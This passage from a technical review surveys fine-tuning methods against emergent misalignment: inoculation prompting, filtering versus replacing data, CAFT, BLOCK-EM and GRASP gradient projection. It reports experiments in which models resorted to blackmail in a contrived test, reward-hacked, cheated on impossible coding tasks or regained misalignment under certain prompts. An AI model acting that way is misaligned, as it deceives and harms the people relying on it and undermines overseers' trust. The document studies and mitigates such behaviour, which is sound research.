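In inoculation prompting, the developer instead asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. The researchers then began every training prompt with "You always speak in Spanish" and left that sentence out of the test prompts. The model now answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompts told it to capitalise, it learned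 to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals in the tests.

Their explanation is that the model has less to learn about a behaviour when the prompt already makes it likely. As in gradient starvation, the push from each example is proportional to the remaining error. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction reduces the error from 0.99 to 0.05, so the initial push toward Spanish is about 20 times weaker, while the push toward capitals is unchanged.

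If the model had instead tied Spanish to the presence of the added prompt, any constant prompt should have worked. But neither a meaningless string of symbols nor a placebo describing an ordinary coding assistant prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

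Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced the emergent misalignment that three datasets caused. One contained only unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habits in the data, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described general malice rather than those habits.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had the same idea independently. One test in their own paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, closely resembles the four scientists problem, because two features predicted the same label. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience score higher recovered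 most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Naming a different feature, such as food, helped much less.

This result is hard to reconcile with the minus sign in Contrastive Prior Steering. Inoculation trains the model to give the right answer after a statement of the misleading rule, while Gao and colleagues train it not to give that answer. Yet the model reportedly relies less on the misleading rule after either kind of training. The fourth method in the AmbiMath table also includes ordinary training with the misleading statement, but it uses the same examples without the statement too, which would undo any inoculation. Training on AmbiMath with only the misleading statement in the prompt would be a simple and useful comparison.

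To choose an inoculation prompt, Wichers and colleagues suggest measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of five cases, this measurement correlated with how well the prompt worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the instructions at all. Chat models can refuse such instructions, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to produce harmful advice often failed to do so. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

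These methods require the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, which nobody did with the bird names. *Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle* (2026) offers a partial solution. It repeated several experiments like the bird-name one on more models and datasets. The surprising traits appeared only with some combinations of model and dataset, and they disappeared when simple context was added to the training prompts. Context that made the trait expected worked best, but generic context that named no trait also helped. This need not contradict Tan and colleagues' failed placebo, which did nothing to make unusual behaviour expected.

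A developer who wanted the favourite-people model to learn "scientists" could put "You especially admire British people" in the training prompts. This would make it less surprising that Faraday is British, but not that he is a scientist. The prompt would also have to mention the period to weaken "nineteenth-century". Nobody seems to have tested inoculation on features that all describe the same person.

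### When the inoculated behaviour returns

Inoculated models can still misbehave under some prompts, including ones that seem harmless. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that system prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could do the same, even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but still present when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

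In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what these prompts have in common. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice, all with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. On average, the copies gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with that prompt. Some of the misaligned answers given with the prompt may simply be the copies obeying it.

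The researchers then tried many other prompts. For each one, they compared the model's internal activity just before it answered with the average activity on the training examples. Prompts that produced more similar activity produced more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 when they compared the meaning of the prompts' text instead. In a similar experiment with capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer could use this method to choose which prompts to test first, though it doesn't show that similar activity causes the behaviour to return.

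Some researchers have replaced the typed prompt with a learned label that ordinary text is unlikely to resemble, with mixed results. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), less reward hacking returned with the label than with other inoculation methods, but the label failed on tasks involving sycophancy and harassment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that related cues increased misalignment even without the label. Synonyms for the label often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

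*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to training examples that show the unwanted trait. The clean examples serve as contrast. They get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the inoculation prompt, so that the model has evidence that similar wording does not call for the trait. This is meant to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the trait. The developer has to know which examples are clean, and a developer who knows that might prefer to delete the others.

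### Why removing examples often fails

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* reported that deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait works surprisingly poorly, though deletion seems safer than leaving them in with a new prompt. The three traits studied in Gemini 3 Flash were expressing distress when a user repeatedly called it wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

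They considered seven explanations. Mild examples of a trait might slip through the filter, or the answers might carry it in a hidden form, as in subliminal learning. The model might have learned a "Gemini" persona in pretraining, or might infer a persona from the examples that remain. The remaining prompts might leave the behaviour undetermined, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. The choice of prompts might encourage the trait. Finally, pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data could change it.

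To narrow down the explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. With Olmo's original answers, or with answers from models made by two other companies, both traits largely disappeared. That rules out the last explanation for these two traits. It also counts against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different weights. The distress depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them.

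The next experiment compared deleting examples with replacing their answers. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. When the researchers used Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the model stopped doubting the date. When they deleted the 734 prompts and used Gemini's answers for the rest, the model doubted the date almost as much as before. They found the same difference for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

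Replacing an example shows the model what to do in that situation, whereas deleting it lets the model generalize from the remaining examples. Google DeepMind couldn't tell whether the trait came back because the model inferred a persona or because the filter missed milder examples. Blackmail was especially hard to contain. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that either model refused was enough to increase it, even though Olmo answered the rest.

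Filtering would not work for the four scientists, because all of them are British and a filter against "British" would delete the whole dataset. Replacing Darwin with Pasteur would keep the dataset the same size and eliminate every rule that requires a person to be British.

### Training broad traits and the reasons for them

Sometimes the developer wants the broadest lesson the data allow. Examples of good behaviour in one kind of situation fit both "behave well" and "behave well in situations like this", and a model that learned either rule would do well on a test made of similar situations. For example, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour.

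Training data that looked less like the test taught a broader lesson. Training a model to advise users on their ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though only the users faced dilemmas in the training conversations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that documents explaining how Claude should act, and why, improved behaviour in new situations more than demonstrations alone did, and that some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Like Gao and colleagues' statements, an explanation can distinguish between rules that fit the examples equally well, because the reason for acting well in one situation usually applies to others.

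Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewards could teach an equally broad lesson. They wrote conversations that called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible harm, in one of twelve fields. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

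In a stricter test, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The beneficial training therefore generalized beyond its field, as harmful training had in earlier work on emergent misalignment.

This effect also depended on which answers earned a reward. When the researchers kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. With the original rewards, it improved significantly on seven.

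Greater caution was only part of what the trained model learned. The rule "refuse when in doubt" would also raise scores on many safety tests, and the trained model did refuse more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

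How broad the lesson is depends partly on how much the evaluations differ. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that tests of deception and of cheating at programming may both measure honesty, which was one of the trained traits. A model that had learned only to be honest could improve on both.

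## Finding and blocking an unwanted feature during training

Contrast examples and inoculation prompting help only a developer who already suspects which feature the model might pick up. Some researchers instead look for the feature inside a fine-tuned model, then train the model again while preventing it from learning that feature.

### Reading the topic from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that a narrow fine-tune changes a model's internal activity even on text unrelated to the training topic. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activity at each of the first five tokens. For each position, they subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences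 over all samples.

They turned these average differences into words in two ways. The first method inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats each word, and records which words the model then predicts. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from lists of numbers in which no reader could have found that preference. With the difference added, its response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included "a cozy cat coffee".

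The researchers measured how informative the differences were by giving them to GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each fine-tune had taught. They used 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and others harmful advice or a word-guessing game. GPT-5 could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions.

| What GPT-5 had | Identified the broad topic | Identified specific details |
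|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example involves baking, a model can lower its loss by always keeping the concept of baking active. To test this, they took the direction in which the fine-tuned and original models' activity differs, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along it with the original's. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

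Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace, even with only a tenth as much web text as fine-tuning text. The web text acts much like contrast examples, but it also made the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for it. *Narrow finetuning is different*, an online essay, adds that what a model learns from narrow data may be unusually fragile. One of its authors also found that models trained on false facts brought them up in only loosely related conversations. But the essay notes that companies let customers run their own narrow fine-tunes, and that the experiments are directly relevant to those.

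The training examples for the favourite-people model share three features, "British", "Victorian" and "science", so the activation differences might well suggest all three at once. Minder and colleagues graded GPT-5 on describing the training, not on predicting answers where candidate rules disagree, so the developer would still need a conflict test to find out which rule the model learned.

### Removing a concept while the model trains

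Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. As *Inoculation Adapters* describes it, the developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and compares its internal activity with the original model's. The developer then uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the directions in which the two differ most, or takes features from a sparse autoencoder instead. For each direction or feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and decides whether it represents the unwanted concept.

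The developer then fine-tunes the original model again. At a few chosen layers, the training program replaces each vector of internal activity h with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted concept. Qᵀh measures how much of each direction h contains, and the subtraction removes it. The gradients pass through the same operation, so the model can't lower its loss by using those directions. After training, the developer switches the operation off.

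*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists a misalignment rate of 0.5% on the insecure-code dataset for CAFT with principal components, compared with 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the CAFT model learned the task less well, writing insecure code 84.8% of the time instead of 93.9%.

CAFT's main drawback is that someone has to recognise the unwanted concept. In *Inoculation Adapters*, a language model did this by scoring each candidate direction from 0 to 100 for relevance, but it needed a written description of the unwanted trait. Across nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits, CAFT was worse on average than the best methods at teaching the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The averages are uncertain, and the researchers took their candidate directions from a different source than the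 original method does. Minder and colleagues also tried CAFT and found that it did little to remove the traces they had measured.

*Inoculation Adapters* introduces a method that supplies the unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. The developer trains a LoRA adapter on examples of that trait alone, freezes it, and attaches it while a second adapter learns from the real data. The finished model keeps only the second adapter. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompting, but the method doesn't depend on a prompt that the model will obey. In one test, every training answer was written in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The models learned to answer in plain French, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to prevent models from learning the cipher. The developer still has to know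 the unwanted trait well enough to collect examples of it.

A gentler approach is to let the model keep a feature but discourage training from strengthening it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and selected 20 sparse autoencoder features. To qualify, a feature had to make the original model misaligned when they steered with it, and make the fine-tuned model less misaligned when they steered the other way. For a feature that fine-tuning had strengthened, they added this penalty to the training loss:

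λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty applies only when the feature is more active than it was in the original model.

Averaged over six training subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. The features all came from the financial model, so models trained on different kinds of harmful data must rely partly on the same features. But misalignment gradually returned over more epochs (passes through the data). Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model after this happened and found features beyond the first 20, in the same layer, that could also produce the behaviour. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

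### A method that needs no label

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if nobody had identified the unwanted feature. Their method, GRASP ("gradient projection of associated spurious patterns"), starts from a causal account of how such features enter the data.

Whoever collects a dataset determines both its task and its tone. In the insecure-code data, the task is to write vulnerable code, and the tone is that of a programmer hiding malicious intent. The two always occur together because of how the data were made, not because the task requires malice. How the data were made also determines which persona gains weight in the persona mixture. The researchers conclude that a developer should remove the new association between task and persona but leave the persona itself alone. For example, a model may need to represent malicious programmers to recognise an attack.

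To find the association, they write the gradient from training example i, for one weight matrix, as

gᵢ = αᵢuvᵀ + Tᵢ

The matrix uvᵀ represents the unwanted feature. It responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u. Tᵢ is the rest of the gradient, which trains the model to do the task.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the unwanted feature is coherent, so every example pushes along the same direction uvᵀ, though the strength αᵢ varies. The second is that the task is complex, so the average of the Tᵢ is spread fairly evenly over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes openings for database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in the source. The third is that the unwanted feature is surprising. A pretrained model can already write code but assigns low probability to a coding assistant being malicious, so the malice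 should produce larger gradients than the coding task.

Fine-tuning adds up these gradients to produce the total weight change ΔW. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of patterns of the form uvᵀ, each with its own strength. Under the three assumptions, the strongest pattern in ΔW should be close to the unwanted feature. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that their overlap, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, is at least

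1 − 2m / (a√r)

minus a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here a is the average strength of the unwanted feature, m is the size of the average task gradient, and r is the number of directions it is spread over. If the unwanted feature is five times as strong as the task and the task covers 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9. If they are equally strong, the guarantee falls to 0.5. If the unwanted feature is half as strong, it falls to zero, and the strongest pattern could be anything.

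GRASP then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix that LoRA adapted, save the strongest pattern uvᵀ in its weight change.
3. Discard the fine-tune and start again from the original model.
4. At every training step, replace each matrix's gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ before passing it to the optimiser.

Suppose u and v are both (1, 0), and G has the rows (6, 1) and (2, 3). The new gradient has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 3), so only the connection from v to u is removed. Because the 1 remains in the first row, the model can still learn to write to the output direction u in response to a different input. GRASP is therefore much narrower than CAFT, which blocks its chosen directions in the layer's activity regardless of what produced them.

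Optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, so some of the blocked pattern could still enter the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in a model trained on bad medical advice. They measured how much of the weight change followed the saved pattern, with 1 meaning all of it. The average was 0.72 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP.

### Insecure code, medical advice and Reddit posts

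The first test used a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers asked it each of eight general questions 100 times and excluded incoherent answers from the misalignment rate. For comparison, they also projected out directions found from answers that a judge had labelled as aligned or misaligned.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
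| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled directions, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled directions, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP's advantage over the better version of CAFT is mostly in task performance, because a misalignment rate of 0.5% is only about four answers in 800. Part of that advantage came from the third epoch. More impressively, misalignment did not return during longer training with GRASP, whereas it did with the labelled directions, as it had in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments.

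In the second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. On medical questions, the model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the training data, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing GRASP's directions from the model's activity during training, as CAFT would, lowered misalignment only to 1.3%, but the model followed the medical style more closely, scoring 2.85.

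The third test used human-written posts from Reddit's finance forums. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the posts' politics, then trained the same small model on 2,385 right-leaning posts and 1,022 neutral ones. They measured how often the model took a right-leaning position on topics such as healthcare, immigration and gun control, and had GPT-4o score the substance of its financial advice from 0 to 5.

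| Model | Right-leaning answers | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| GRASP's directions removed from activity in training | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| GRASP's directions removed from activity after training | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 39.7% | 0.99 |

GRASP removed more than half of the political drift and gave the best financial advice of the four fine-tuned models. But the original model gave much better advice than any of them, so by this measure the training data were harmful. A method that simply made the model learn less from the data would also reduce the drift and improve the advice. The experiment therefore can't show that GRASP removes a slant while still letting the model learn something useful.

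It isn't clear that the removed pattern was political, either. Three in ten of the posts were neutral, but all the posts had the casual style of Reddit. If that style was the strongest pattern, blocking it could have reduced the political drift indirectly. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute some of the ordinary fine-tune's poor advice to the casual style.

### Is the unwanted feature the more surprising one?

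GRASP depends most on this assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the medical and Reddit models, the strongest pattern accounted for just over 60% of the variance in the weight change and was more than twice as strong as the next. These figures show that one pattern dominated, but not which feature it represents. *Watch the Weights* (2025) interprets the strongest patterns in a weight change as the key capabilities that fine-tuning introduced, which a developer would often want.

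Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reply that if the strongest pattern had been the task, blocking it would have ruined the model's performance on insecure code. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A model that can learn new ways to be misaligned can presumably also learn new ways to do a task, and performance rose from 86.2% to 92.3% with another epoch.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers some evidence against the assumption. Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would move Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct toward misaligned answers to unrelated questions. If malice dominated the gradient, insecure code should have had a far larger effect than the same code requested for a class, but the difference was only about 7%. However, the two datasets also did not produce the usual difference in the model's answers after full training, so this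 model may be a poor test case.

When the assumption fails, the theorem guarantees nothing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe this as a strength, because there is then no claim that the method has found an unwanted feature. But the algorithm still computes a strongest pattern for every matrix and blocks it. If the wanted feature is the more surprising one, GRASP will block the feature the developer wants. The researchers suggest inspecting the patterns first and judging whether to remove them, but this again requires someone to recognise the concept.

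Tan and colleagues' mathematics answers, which were in Spanish and in capital letters, would make a good test. One developer might want the model to learn only the Spanish, and another only the capitals. GRASP uses only the model and the data, which are the same for both, so it would block the same patterns and could satisfy at most one developer.

The four scientists are an even harder case because "British" and "scientist" are about equally simple and unsurprising, and both occur in every example. The strongest pattern would probably combine them with "nineteenth-century" and perhaps the habit of stating a preference. GRASP seems better suited to data in which examples of a varied task share a single odd tone.

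### When projection fails or removes too much

Nadaf tested projection directly and got very different results from GRASP's. To find the unwanted directions, Nadaf ran the original model, before any fine-tuning, on identical answers under two system prompts. One described the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and Nadaf compared the model's internal activity under each.

Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tune lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf measured misalignment and task performance on the same alignment scale, so anything that made all the answers more aligned would lower the task score too.

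Removing the directions from the weight gradients instead barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7%. This doesn't refute GRASP, because directions found through prompts may not be the ones that fine-tuning writes to.

Another of Nadaf's experiments comes closer to GRASP. Nadaf took directions from the weight changes of three misaligned models and kept a new fine-tune from using them. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP still differs in that it takes its patterns from a first fine-tune on the same data and uses a separate pattern for each matrix. Running GRASP on Nadaf's model would show whether these differences explain GRASP's success.

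### Why a small edit changes behaviour elsewhere

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning a model on a few examples can leave all its other answers unchanged. They studied models trained by gradient descent on squared error, with weight changes small enough that the outputs change almost linearly with the weights.

The simplest case is a model whose output is w · x, where w is the weight vector and x is the input. Suppose training has to raise the output for one input, a, by 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that achieves this, adding a/‖a‖² to w. The output for any other input b then changes by (a · b)/‖a‖². If both inputs have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.3, the output for b rises by 0.3. That output stays the same only if a and b are perpendicular.

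In a neural network, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights take the place of a and b. Two inputs that look unrelated can have similar gradients, and then training on one also changes the answer to the other. Leaving out some constants, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

average squared change elsewhere ≥ γ² × average squared change on the training examples

γ measures tangent-space overlap. Of all the directions in which the training examples could push the weights, one affects behaviour on the other inputs least. γ² is the average squared effect on those inputs of a step of length one in that direction. If even that step has an effect, fitting the examples must change behaviour on the other inputs.

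They tested this on linear models and small networks, including one with an attention layer. After pretraining each model on two kinds of input, they changed the labels of 32 examples of one kind, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured how much its outputs changed for the other kind. In the attention model, the average squared change was 0.006 when the two kinds varied along entirely separate directions and 0.149 when they varied along all the same directions. A penalty that kept the weights close to their original values reduced the change, but it was still large when the overlap was large.

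In another experiment, Awasthi and colleagues found that outputs changed more for inputs further from the training examples, and they conclude that closeness to the training data doesn't explain spillover. But they increased the distance by making the inputs larger, and larger inputs produce larger output changes in any linear model. The result need not conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment fades with distance, because Li and colleagues measured distance by the direction of a model's internal activity, not its size.

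The theorem limits what a developer can achieve by keeping the weight change small, whether through a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on weight movement. GRASP, CAFT and training only the last layers instead change which directions are available, while the persona-preserving penalty acts on the model's outputs under another prompt. Any overlap in the directions that remain will still cause changes elsewhere.

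It is uncertain how much this matters for large language models. Awasthi and colleagues didn't test any, and language models usually train with a different loss. The guarantee also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect and more examples add more directions. For 6,000 examples of insecure code, the guaranteed spread might be close to zero, although the actual spread is large.

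A developer would not want to remove all the overlap, because useful lessons spread through it too. For the favourite-people model to learn "scientists" from four names, training on Faraday has to change its answer about Einstein. The developer would want to keep that overlap and remove the one between Faraday and Thackeray, which requires deciding beforehand that the answer about Einstein should change and the answer about Thackeray should not.
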